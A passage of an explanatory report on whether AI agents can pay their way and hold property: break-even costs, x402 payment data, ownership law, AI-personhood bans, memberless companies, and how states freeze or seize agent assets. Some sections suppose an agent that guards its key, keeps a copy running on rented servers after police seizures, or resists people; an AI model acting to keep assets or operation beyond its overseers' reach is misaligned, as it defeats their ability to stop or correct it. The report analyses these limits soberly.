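An agent with customers might stop needing a sponsor. Qu and colleagues use the break-even condition E[R] ≥ C, which requires the agent's expected revenue to cover computing, tools, fees and failed attempts. The failure rate can determine whether an agent breaks even. Suppose an agent sells short research summaries for 5 cents each, and the buyer's facilitator pays the transaction fee. Each attempt costs 2 cents in model and tool use, and half of them fail, so a usable summary costs 4 cents on average. If the agent's server costs $4 a month, it needs 400 sales a month to break even. If only a fifth of attempts failed, a usable summary would cost 2.5 cents and 160 sales would be enough.

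Qu and colleagues thought in April 2026 that agents could not yet meet this condition reliably, for several reasons:

- Agents did badly at whole jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% to a professional standard.
- Small mistakes early in a long job spread through the later steps.
- Agents have to adapt as prices and websites change, but when they alter their own instructions or memory, they can get worse at things they used to do well.
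- Few tests measure revenue and cost together. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which might have been a profit or a loss depending on what it spent.

The 2.5% figure is from 2025, and newer models are much better at long tasks. The lack of evidence about profit matters more now. A more capable agent may earn more, but it may also use far more computing power. Competitors with the same model can also offer the same work.

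Later evidence suggests that competition is a serious obstacle. In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers running on language models undercut one another until their prices fell below their cost per unit. Training might correct this, and the researchers tried it. Agents did better in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026). Some sold documents, another turned them into answers, and every agent ended with a profit. But researchers designed that market and supplied its customers.

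Real sellers on x402 earn very little. Bitquery found that the median address that took payments on Base in August 2026 collected $2.50 for the month. The agent in the example would take in that much from 50 sales, leaving it 50 cents towards its $4 server. Most of these sellers are probably abandoned experiments, since fewer than 6% of July's sellers took any payment in August. But about 1,300 had received ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of those were still trading a month later. Some may be making a profit, but the ledger records only sellers' income, not their computing costs, so nobody can tell from this data whether any AI agent covers its costs.

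The sums also leave out network fees, which come to about a fifth of a typical payment on Base. Facilitators cover these fees in the hope of making money later, so an agent could break even on its own accounts while its trade still depended on the subsidy.

### Who are the final buyers and sellers?

Agents handle the transactions in all these markets, but people or their companies are at both ends.

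| Market | Who pays in the end | Who benefits in the end |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Developers and companies that fund wallets | Owners of the services, and whoever uses the agents' work |
| Agent investment projects | People who buy the tokens | Mostly a few early holders |
| Project Deal | Anthropic and its employees | The employees |
| Economy of Minds | The researchers, who pay for the computing | The researchers, who get the answers |

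None of these markets produces everything it needs to run. They rely on rented or donated servers that people build and repair, and Allen and colleagues point out that an administrator can shut down an agent's server even if the agent has a wallet.

Closure in rules is harder to judge, because an x402 payment needs no approval from a court or bank. But sellers accept USDC because they expect to exchange it for dollars, so they rely on a company's promise made under human law. The protocol allows other tokens, and agents could in theory choose one of their own, but sellers who have to pay rent and salaries would have little use for it. Visa, which studied x402 with the data company Artemis, notes that there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong after passing through several agents. An agent that pays for a forecast and receives nothing may therefore have no remedy, but that doesn't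 mean agents have a system of rules they accept.

The virtual money in Economy of Minds depends on human design and enforcement, though it looks more independent because no person outside the experiment would accept it. It matters to the agents only because the researchers' software uses it to decide which of them act and which are removed. The software would keep deducting their bids even if they all stopped treating it as money, so the money doesn't depend on their acceptance.

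The agent markets that come closest to being closed in trade are fake. Ling and colleagues found four groups of wallets that moved $779,489 among themselves and sent no money to anyone outside. On the ledger, each group looks like the circuit between the compute, repair and power firms. But those firms' tokens pay for electricity, repairs and computing time, and there is no sign that these wallets bought anything. To identify a market that is really closed in trade, an observer would need evidence of what the agents delivered as well as what they paid.

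The more genuine x402 payments seem to follow human demand. Wallets that paid services in Coinbase's catalogue and had no known link to the seller were usually much busier at some hours than at others, while wallets that made fictitious payments ran at almost the same rate day and night. AI agents don't need to sleep, so the daily rhythm suggests that many of the buyers were working for people.

If agents were starting to live off trade with each other, each would pay its suppliers out of what its customers had paid, so money would pass through several agents before leaving the market. Ling and colleagues looked for such chains and found almost none. Money went from wallets to a few large recipients and rarely flowed back, and the largest recipients shared hardly any customers. Grigera Naón reports that about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30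 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers are using agents for continuing work. That is probably right, but it also means that the agents are mostly spending money they were given, not money they earned.

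## Who legally owns what an AI agent holds?

Most AI agents spend money that a person or company gave them, so it is usually clear who owns it. Ownership is harder to determine when an agent has earned the money, or when nobody can find whoever set the agent up. No major legal system lets an AI agent own anything, so a court has to choose an owner from among the people and companies connected to the agent.

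### Control, possession and ownership

Someone *controls* a token if they can move it, which on a ledger means having the secret key. They *possess* a thing if they physically hold it, as a data center operator holds the drives in its racks. They *own* something if they have a right to it that everyone else must respect, including whoever controls or possesses it.

The three can differ even for a single wallet. Suppose a company with human shareholders owns the repair firm, and the firm's agent pays for parts from a wallet containing 1,000 USDC. The wallet's key is on a drive in a rented server hall.

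| Event | Who controls the coins | Who possesses the drive | Who owns the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays suppliers as usual | The agent | The hall's operator | The company |
| A technician secretly copies the key | The agent and the technician | The hall's operator | The company |
| The technician moves the coins to a new wallet | The technician | The hall's operator | The company |
| The technician spends them at a car dealer who suspects nothing | The dealer | The hall's operator | Probably the dealer |
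| Instead of the theft, a fire destroys the only copy of the key | Nobody | Nobody | The company |

The ledger accepts a signature from either the agent or the technician, so the technician is a thief only because the company authorised the agent, and not the technician, to spend the coins.

A thief normally can't give a buyer good title. A 2022 addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American states' commercial law, makes an exception for digital assets. It protects a buyer who pays in good faith, gains control of the asset and knows of no competing claim. Most states have adopted the addition. Control therefore helps to decide who owns a digital asset, but the rule protects only a "person", so an AI agent can't invoke it for itself.

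### The person behind the agent

Courts are likely to treat an AI agent's earnings like the coins in a vending machine, which belong to whoever runs the machine. Laws in nearly every American state already let programs make contracts that nobody has reviewed, and those contracts bind the people or companies that use the programs.

In April 2017, after a fault on the Quoine exchange, a trading program run by a company called B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the court considered what its programmer had known when writing the software. Nobody suggested that the gains belonged to the program. The court's test would work less well for a language model, because its maker can't foresee most of its trades, but that affects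 whether a deal is valid more than who owns the proceeds.

Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, agrees that existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. The harder cases are agents that anonymous developers release onto computers with many different owners.

Owning the machine does not always settle who owns its output. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled on two inventions that Stephen Thaler attributed to his AI system, DABUS. It held that only a person can be an inventor under British patent law, and it rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. The rule he relied on, which gives the owner of a cow its calf, applies to physical things. A token is not physical either, but only one holder can have it at a time, unlike an idea, so a court would probably find it easier to assign to an owner.

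A British act of December 2025 confirmed that digital assets can be property even if they fit neither traditional legal category, but it did not make AI systems capable of owning them. In a discussion paper that July, the Law Commission of England and Wales had raised the possibility of legal personality for AI without recommending it.

### What American states have legislated

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, provides that AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts and lawmakers from granting legal personhood to AI or recognizing it in AI, and the ban also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. Utah defines legal personhood as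 the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person.

Neither law specifies who owns what an AI system holds. In Utah, an agent can't own its wallet because ownership is a right of legal persons, but the statute leaves the question of who does own it to ordinary property law.

Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such laws, and criticises the laws for having no expiry date or provision for scientific review. Its count includes North Dakota, but Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) explains that lawmakers there removed the ban before passing the bill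 and kept only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill apparently went no further, since High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the bill's sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas on AI.

Under *H. B. No. 469*, a bill pending in the Ohio General Assembly, no AI system would count as an entity "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything a system generates or manages would be "attributed to the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

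One company could train the model, another deploy it as the repair firm's agent and a third operate it day to day, and the Ohio bill doesn't rank their claims. The word "controlling" is also odd, because an agent that has the key to its tokens controls them whether or not Ohio recognises that control.

As of August 2026, the Ohio House Technology and Innovation Committee's page listed three hearings on the bill and no vote. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends at the end of December 2026.

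### When nobody can find the owner

Suppose an anonymous developer starts an agent with $500 in tokens and disappears. Two years later the agent has $80,000, most of it from selling research.

A developer who has simply lost touch still owns the $500, because disappearing doesn't end ownership. Someone who finds lost property has a better claim to it than anyone except the true owner.

If the developer deliberately gave up the tokens, for instance by announcing it and destroying every copy of the key except the agent's, the tokens may count as abandoned. In common-law countries such as the United States, the first person to take abandoned property and mean to keep it generally becomes its owner. But taking the tokens requires the key, and an agent that guards its key can keep others from getting it indefinitely. The tokens might then have no owner, while the agent went on spending them.

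Other rules give ownerless property to the state. When a company registered in England is dissolved, the Crown takes whatever it still owned as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. American states require banks and many other businesses to hand over accounts that customers have left untouched for several years, and then hold the money for the owner to claim. The American rule works when an exchange holds the agent's money, but not when the agent has its own key, because there is no business to send the demand to. The rule also doesn't cover an account that trades every day, because it isn't dormant.

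It is even harder to say who owns the $79,500 the agent earned, because the developer never had it. On the vending-machine view, it belongs to the developer, who still owns the agent. If the developer gave up the agent as well, a court might have to choose between the owner of the servers, the state and nobody. The customers would have little claim because they got the research they paid for. There is no settled answer. Ohio's bill would attribute the money to the person responsible for the agent, but that doesn't identify an owner if nobody knows who that person is.

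### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI system linked to a fortune, had a publicly known creator. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, built the chatbot on Meta's open Llama model and connected it to the social network X in June 2024. It wrote jokes, poems and sermons for an invented religion based on an obscene internet meme. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, the investor Marc Andreessen gave the chatbot $50,000 in bitcoin that July, and the money went to Ayrey's wallet.

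In October somebody linked a new token called GOAT to the bot, which endorsed it. Traders sent tokens to a wallet set up in the bot's name. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) put the wallet's holding in mid-October at 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, and the value later passed $1 million. Some people called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. Ettinger, a journalist at the *Daily Dot*, doubted that the bot was getting rich on its own.

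Ayrey controlled the bot's wallet. In a post relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he wrote that he managed it, held another 1.25 million GOAT himself, and would move the bot's wallet to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". He also influenced the bot's output. He told Agnew in an interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he chose which branches of the model's text to continue.

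It is less clear who owned the tokens. If the senders meant them for the bot, they were trying to give them to something that can't legally receive a gift. A court could have treated Ayrey as the owner, or as holding the tokens for whatever purpose the senders had in mind. A trust for the bot would have had a similar problem, because a trust normally needs a beneficiary who can sue if the trustee misbehaves. Many American states make exceptions for purposes such as looking after a pet, but a person still has to enforce those trusts.

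Ayrey chose a foundation, which avoids this difficulty because it is itself a legal person and can own assets for a stated purpose. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the foundation manages the wallet and the bot's intellectual property, as a short-term step towards making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. The wallet's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, were later sold to a private buyer. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey made the sale conditional on the tokens being "held responsibly". The foundation could separate the bot's money from Ayrey's, but people still decided what to do with it.

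### Companies that an AI system could run

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a company could do without people altogether. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. The method has four steps:

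1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The company acquires money and other property.
4. The person resigns, leaving a company with no members that still follows the program.

The AI system would not be a legal person, but it would direct an LLC, a legal person that could own land, sign contracts and sue. However, the model statute many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replied that this rule is only a default. The statute lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and this isn't one of them.

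Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that the statutes as a whole don't allow a company to continue without members. A judge would probably agree with him, since a legislature that provided for dissolution after 90 days without members is unlikely to have wanted companies to continue indefinitely without them. But the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki pointed out in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that states compete for company registrations and generally recognise one another's companies, so it could be enough for one state to allow memberless companies. In a variant of the arrangement, two companies are each other's only member, so neither is ever without one.

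Laws against AI personhood do little to stop this. The sponsor of Utah's bill told a committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but Liebman observes that corporations are still persons in Utah. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI. Ohio's bill would do more by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a director, officer or manager, but a human director could still sign whatever the agent proposed.

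Since 2021, Wyoming has let a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members run it through smart contracts, register as an LLC. As first passed, the law also let smart contracts manage the company in place of its members, provided the contracts could be updated. A second Wyoming law, in force since July 2024, covers ledger-based nonprofit associations with at least 100 members. In the Cayman Islands, a foundation company can exist without members if it has a supervisor.

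| Route | What an AI system could do | What it would need from people |
|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | Make every decision | A founder, a state register, a representative to receive legal papers, a court that accepts the agreement |
| Wyoming DAO company | Direct the smart contracts | Members, the register, a representative, a court |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | Carry out members' votes | At least 100 members and a court |
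| Cayman foundation company | Advise the directors, or instruct them if the rules allow | A registrar, directors, a supervisor, a licensed secretary, a court |

The Wyoming association comes closest to existing without a registry, because it can form without filing papers. It still needs a court to treat it as a legal person when somebody disputes its property.

Property that an agent holds through a company is therefore the kind that depends most on human recognition. If Wyoming dissolved the company, the agent could still move tokens with its key, but it would lose the company's bank account and any land titles.

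### A legal person with limited rights

Some legal scholars propose giving AI systems a legal status of their own, with only the rights and duties that serve a purpose. An agent might have to register and either deposit some money or buy insurance. It could then own assets and make contracts, and people it harmed could sue it for those assets. It would not get a vote or a right to life. Hadfield and Koh suggest a version of this in which the agent itself is liable and a court could seize its assets. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein favour property and contract rights for AI systems because they think systems with something to lose would have less reason to fight people.

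Legal theory poses no great obstacle to an AI system owning assets. Liebman describes two leading accounts of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, and ships and cities already qualify. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and burdens. Under either theory, a legislature could let an AI system hold assets and be sued without giving it any other rights or duties.

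Roman law achieved something similar without creating a new legal person. A slave could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, which legally belonged to the master. People who dealt with the slave could sue the master, but usually only for as much as the fund contained. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has discussed a digital version for robots.

That cap also prompts the main objection. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability for what their machines do. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill had the same worry, and says in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that he wanted to make sure "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI".

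Suppose each job the repair firm's agent does carries a 2% risk of a fire that would cost a customer $50,000, and a $300 inspection would remove the risk. The expected damage is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, so the inspection is worth doing. But if the agent alone is liable and has only $5,000, its expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000 = $100, and it saves money by skipping the inspection. The developer can make this worse by withdrawing the profits every month, so that the agent never has more than $5,000 to lose.

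A minimum deposit would help, because the inspection pays for itself once the agent has at least $300/0.02 = $15,000 at stake, though compensating the customer in full would take $50,000. A legislature could also let victims sue the developer for whatever the agent couldn't pay. This would answer most of the objection, but it would remove much of the reason for making the agent a legal person, except where nobody can find a developer to sue.

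Refusing AI agents legal personhood doesn't stop developers from shielding themselves from liability, because a developer can already put an agent into an LLC with $5,000 in its account. A separate provision of Ohio's bill would let victims pursue a parent company that had deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to pay for damage.

The European Union considered limited legal personality and dropped it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for compensating for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people and companies that provide and use them.

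## Which assets held by AI agents can be seized?

A court can reach what an AI agent holds even if the law doesn't recognise the agent as an owner. Freezing an asset stops anyone from using or moving it, seizing it gives the authorities control, and forfeiture makes the state its owner. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that the same tokens can go through all three steps without the victim getting anything back. How far and how fast the authorities get depends mostly on whether a company or official can already control the asset.

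### Tokens with and without an issuer

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. The hackers ended up with stablecoins, bitcoin and ether, which differ in how easily they can be frozen. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971 million of its dollar stablecoin, USDT, 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. The attacker still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, because those currencies have no issuer that could freeze them.

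To freeze a stablecoin, the issuer adds an address to a blocklist in the token's smart contract, which then rejects transfers from that address. The holder still has the secret key but can no longer use it to move the money. An issuer can do this before any court is involved. In the Binance case, *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) reports that American authorities got a restraining order only on 12 November, two weeks after the first freezes. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law, requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful freeze orders.

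Freezing tokens is easier than recovering them. On 23 November the government asked a court to order the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC at 36 addresses. In its complaint, which Marquez quotes, the government concedes that Circle "does not have the technical ability to transfer" the frozen tokens to the United States, but Circle has agreed to issue replacements if the court orders forfeiture. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the total frozen, seized or returned at over $2.9 billion, which is less than half of what the hackers took.

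A freeze can also affect people who had nothing to do with a crime. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) notes that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. An agent that sells research to strangers could lose the use of its balance because of where a customer's money came from. Agents already face this risk, since nearly all the value that moves through the x402 payment system is in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

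To seize bitcoin or ether, authorities usually have to get the key that controls it. In November 2021, US investigators searched the home of James Zhong, who had stolen bitcoin from the Silk Road drug market nine years earlier. They found the keys to more than 50,000 bitcoin, then worth over $3.3 billion, on devices in an underfloor safe and on a small computer in a popcorn tin. An AI agent's key also has to be stored on some machine, so police with a warrant for the machine may be able to take the money too.

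Some ledgers have managers who can move assets without the holder's key. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a ledger built on top of Ethereum, moved some of the stolen Binance assets without the attackers' key. An AI agent that holds its own tokens on such a ledger keeps them only as long as the managers choose not to move them.

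### Accounts, machines and land

An agent with a balance at an exchange has even less control, because the exchange holds the keys and only owes its customer the money. The exchange can lock the account at once, either by its own choice or under a court order. Customers can also lose money if the company holding it fails. In January 2023, an American bankruptcy judge ruled that about $4.2 billion in interest-bearing accounts at the crypto lender Celsius belonged to Celsius, so the account holders had to claim as ordinary creditors.

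A company that rents out servers can stop an agent running on them without going to court. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its account for failing to remove violent posts. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. A host could use similar contract terms against an agent, and a government could order it to do so.

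Police have to find and physically reach servers owned by an agent's operators to seize them. Malaysian police did this in Miri in 2021, when they confiscated 1,069 Bitcoin mining machines from people accused of stealing electricity and then crushed the machines with a steamroller. A machine's maker or seller may be able to disable it remotely. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where it would not start because the dealer's side had locked it remotely. A manufacturer could similarly disable a robot that needs its software, even if an AI agent had paid for the robot in full.

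Land is usually the slowest asset to take. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that the government must normally give an owner notice and a hearing before seizing real estate for forfeiture. The delay gives an agent little protection, since land can't be moved in the meantime and its power connection can be cut much faster. Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off power to the country's Bitcoin miners in late January 2022, when electricity was short.

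| Asset | Who can take, freeze or disable it | Usual legal step | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-held tokens | Whoever gets the key; on some ledgers, a committee | Search warrant, then forfeiture | Minutes with the key, perhaps never without it |
| Company-issued stablecoins | The issuer | The issuer's terms or a court order | Under an hour at best |
| Balance at an exchange | The exchange | The exchange's terms, a warrant or a restraining order | Minutes to days |
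| Rented computing | The host | Contract terms or a court order | Minutes to days |
| Owned servers and robots | Police, creditors with a court judgment, sometimes the maker | Warrant or forfeiture; none for a remote lock | Days to months; minutes for a remote lock |
| Land | The state or creditors | Forfeiture, compulsory purchase or a debt judgment | Months to years |
| Power connection | The grid operator or power company | Contract terms, a regulator's order or an emergency rule | Minutes to weeks |

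Of the assets in the table, only self-held tokens can be impossible for anyone to seize, but an agent can't run on tokens. Everything it physically runs on is in a particular place and subject to the law there.

### Suing the property itself

On 14 October 2025, the US Department of Justice filed a lawsuit that named 127,271 bitcoin as the defendant. Its *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) alleges that the coins came from fraud and money laundering by Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose chairman, Chen Zhi, ran compounds where trafficked workers were forced to carry out online scams. Chen was at large when the suit was filed. The department valued the coins at about $15 billion and said they had previously been in wallets that no company managed.

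A lawsuit *in rem*, meaning "against a thing", does not require an owner in the dock. An American case goes roughly like this:

1. The government files a complaint that identifies the property and explains its connection to a crime.
2. It publishes a notice and writes to anyone it knows might have a claim.
3. Anyone who does has a limited time, usually a month or two, to come forward.
4. If somebody contests the case, the government has to show that the connection is more likely than not. An owner who didn't know about the crime, or who did everything reasonable to stop it, can keep the property.
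5. If nobody comes forward, the court can give the property to the government by default.

Winning in court doesn't give the government the private key to a wallet, but it already had the Prince Group coins in its own wallets when it sued. It hasn't explained how it got them. The analysis company Arkham had reported that somebody took a similar amount in December 2020 from Lubian, a mining operation named in the complaint. According to Arkham, they probably exploited keys that Lubian's software had generated with too little randomness. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* describes a March 2026 motion in which Chen's lawyers criticized gaps in the government's timeline.

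These lawsuits began with ships, whose owners were often overseas. The case closest to an AI agent's may be that of the *Malek Adhel*, an armed brig whose captain attacked other vessels in 1840 without the knowledge of its owners in New York. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the ship's forfeiture, although it accepted that the owners were innocent. Someone whose AI system used their server hall for fraud without their knowledge would be in much the same position, but a modern statute would let an innocent owner keep the hall.

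If the hall had no known owner, forfeiture might be easier. The AI agent could not file a claim, because only a legal person can, so the government would win by default as long as it could show a crime.

It could be difficult to identify a crime that justifies seizing an AI agent's assets. The Prince Group complaint relies partly on wire fraud, which a person has to commit knowingly and intentionally. The *Malek Adhel*'s captain was a person who could commit a crime. If an agent's developer disappeared years ago and the agent starts cheating customers on its own, there may be no one with the required intent. If the agent earns its money honestly, the government has no crime to rely on.

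Legislators could close this gap by making forfeiture depend on what a machine did, regardless of anyone's state of mind. American law already lets the government seize contaminated food without proving that anyone meant to contaminate it.

### A program that nobody could own

Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, pools users' tokens so that outsiders can't easily connect deposits with withdrawals. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts. Two years later the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. This made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts, and six users sued.

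The Treasury had relied on a law that allows the president to block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property under that law. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody could own these contracts because nobody could alter them, delete them or keep others from using them. The judges acknowledged the technology's serious downsides but said that updating the law was up to Congress.

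The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The next month a district court in Texas ruled the original listing unlawful and barred the department from enforcing it. But prosecutors had also charged the developers. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 an American jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on more serious charges.

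Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but *Van Loon* gives such agents very little legal protection. The ruling is about one statute and applies to a program, not the tokens that pass through it. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at Tornado Cash addresses soon after the sanctions began, and nothing in the decision would have prevented that. The ruling also doesn't cover the ordinary servers that an agent runs on, which somebody can own, alter and switch off.

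### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The largest test so far of whether a government can stop a ledger by shutting down its machines began in May 2021, when the Chinese government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Over the next few weeks, one province after another ordered its mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from about 44% in May to zero in July.

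The miners' combined computing power fell from about 180 quintillion guesses per second in mid-May to around half that by early July. For a while, blocks that should take ten minutes often took much longer. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks to match the power available, and on 3 July it cut the difficulty by about 28%, the largest cut in its history.

The adjustment also gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand. At the time, the system paid out roughly 900 new bitcoins a day, however many machines competed for them, so if half the machines stopped, each of the others would earn about twice as much once the difficulty had adjusted. By the end of August, the United States had about 35% of total mining power, up from 17% in April, while Kazakhstan had 18% and Russia 11%. Total mining power was back at its May level by December.

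Some of the mining machines had never left China. In September the Cambridge figures showed about 22% of mining power there again, far more than miners could have built in a few weeks. Many miners had probably hidden their location during the summer. The fall in total mining power is therefore a better measure of what the ban switched off than the fall in China's reported share.

People kept making payments throughout the ban, and Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. A large country acting alone could not stop the ledger. But the ledger recovered on machines in other countries, where people let miners plug them in. The miners who went to Kazakhstan lost that permission the following winter, when the grid operator cut off their power. The ban doesn't show what would have happened if the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia had closed their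 mines too.

AI agents would cope less well than Bitcoin with a similar loss of machines. Bitcoin can process as many payments with half its machines as with all of them, because the network adjusts the difficulty of mining. If agents lose half their servers, they can do only about half as much work. Their machines are also harder to move. A mining machine needs little more than power, cooling and a modest internet connection, whereas large AI models run on expensive chips joined by fast networks, in buildings that take a long time to replace.

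### Protection that owners stop noticing

The law also protects property from thieves and rivals. After hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, the company sued North Korea in an American court. Lagonsin's *Bybit sues North Korea over USD $1.5 billion theft* (2026) reports that Bybit obtained an injunction freezing identified assets even though it couldn't name their holders. After the Binance theft, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered 18 firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026).

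Owners can have rights against a state that has seized their money. Britain holds 61,245 bitcoin from a fraud against Chinese investors. Daodu (2026), in *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*, reports an October ruling that Chinese law determines the victims' rights in the bitcoin. Daodu also mentions a British officer who went to prison for stealing 50 seized bitcoin.

An agent gets this protection only through an owner that the law recognises. If a thief copies the key of an agent that belongs to a company, the company can call the police and sue. If nobody owns the agent or its tokens, nobody has standing to sue. Taking the tokens may not even be theft, which English law defines as dishonestly taking property "belonging to another". Breaking into someone else's server to copy the key would still be a crime against the server's owner.

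The same loss of security can make a physical business unprofitable. Suppose a hall contains $3 million of servers and earns $250,000 a year before thefts. While police answer its alarms, there is a 1% chance each year that thieves will empty it, so the expected annual loss is $30,000. If the police stopped coming and the chance rose to 10%, the expected loss would be $300,000, more than the hall earns. Insurance would not solve this, because an insurer needs a policyholder with a recognised interest in the servers and would charge far more to cover an unprotected hall. Guards could replace some of the lost protection, at a cost.

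Without recognised title, the hall would also be hard to sell or borrow against, because a buyer or lender could not count on a court to uphold the deal.

American cannabis shops already operate with only partial legal recognition. They are legal in many states but not under federal law, so federal bankruptcy courts generally turn them away and many banks avoid them. As a result, the shops keep a lot of cash, which attracts armed robbers. They can still call the local police, but an agent without a recognised owner could not rely on that protection.

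### An agent with $10 million

Suppose an agent controls assets worth $10 million, and police take the servers it owns. Another copy of the agent is running on rented machines and can use the same keys and accounts. The police then ask the issuer of the agent's stablecoins and the exchange it uses to freeze its money, and both agree.

| Asset | Value at the start | Usable once the servers are gone | Usable after the freezes |
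|---|---|---|---|
| Self-held tokens | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Stablecoins | $2.0m | $2.0m | 0 |
| Balance at an exchange | $1.0m | $1.0m | 0 |
| Prepaid rented computing | $0.5m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Owned servers | $2.5m | 0 | 0 |
| Robots | $0.5m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Land and power connection | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| **Total** | **$10.0m** | **$7.5m** | **$4.5m** |

The last total overstates what the agent can do. The land and power connection now serve an empty hall, and selling them would require a legal owner and a land registry. Only the $2 million in tokens is easy to spend. It would cover 40 months of rented computing at $50,000 a month, if a host accepts the tokens and the police didn't find the key on the servers they seized.

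Whether the agent keeps running then depends on the $500,000 of rented computing, the smallest financial item in the table. If the host closes the account, or if there was never a second copy, the agent stops. The tokens would still be on the ledger, and the company or person behind the agent might be able to recover them with a backup of the key, but the agent could no longer use any of the $10 million.

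## How can dependence on human work be measured?

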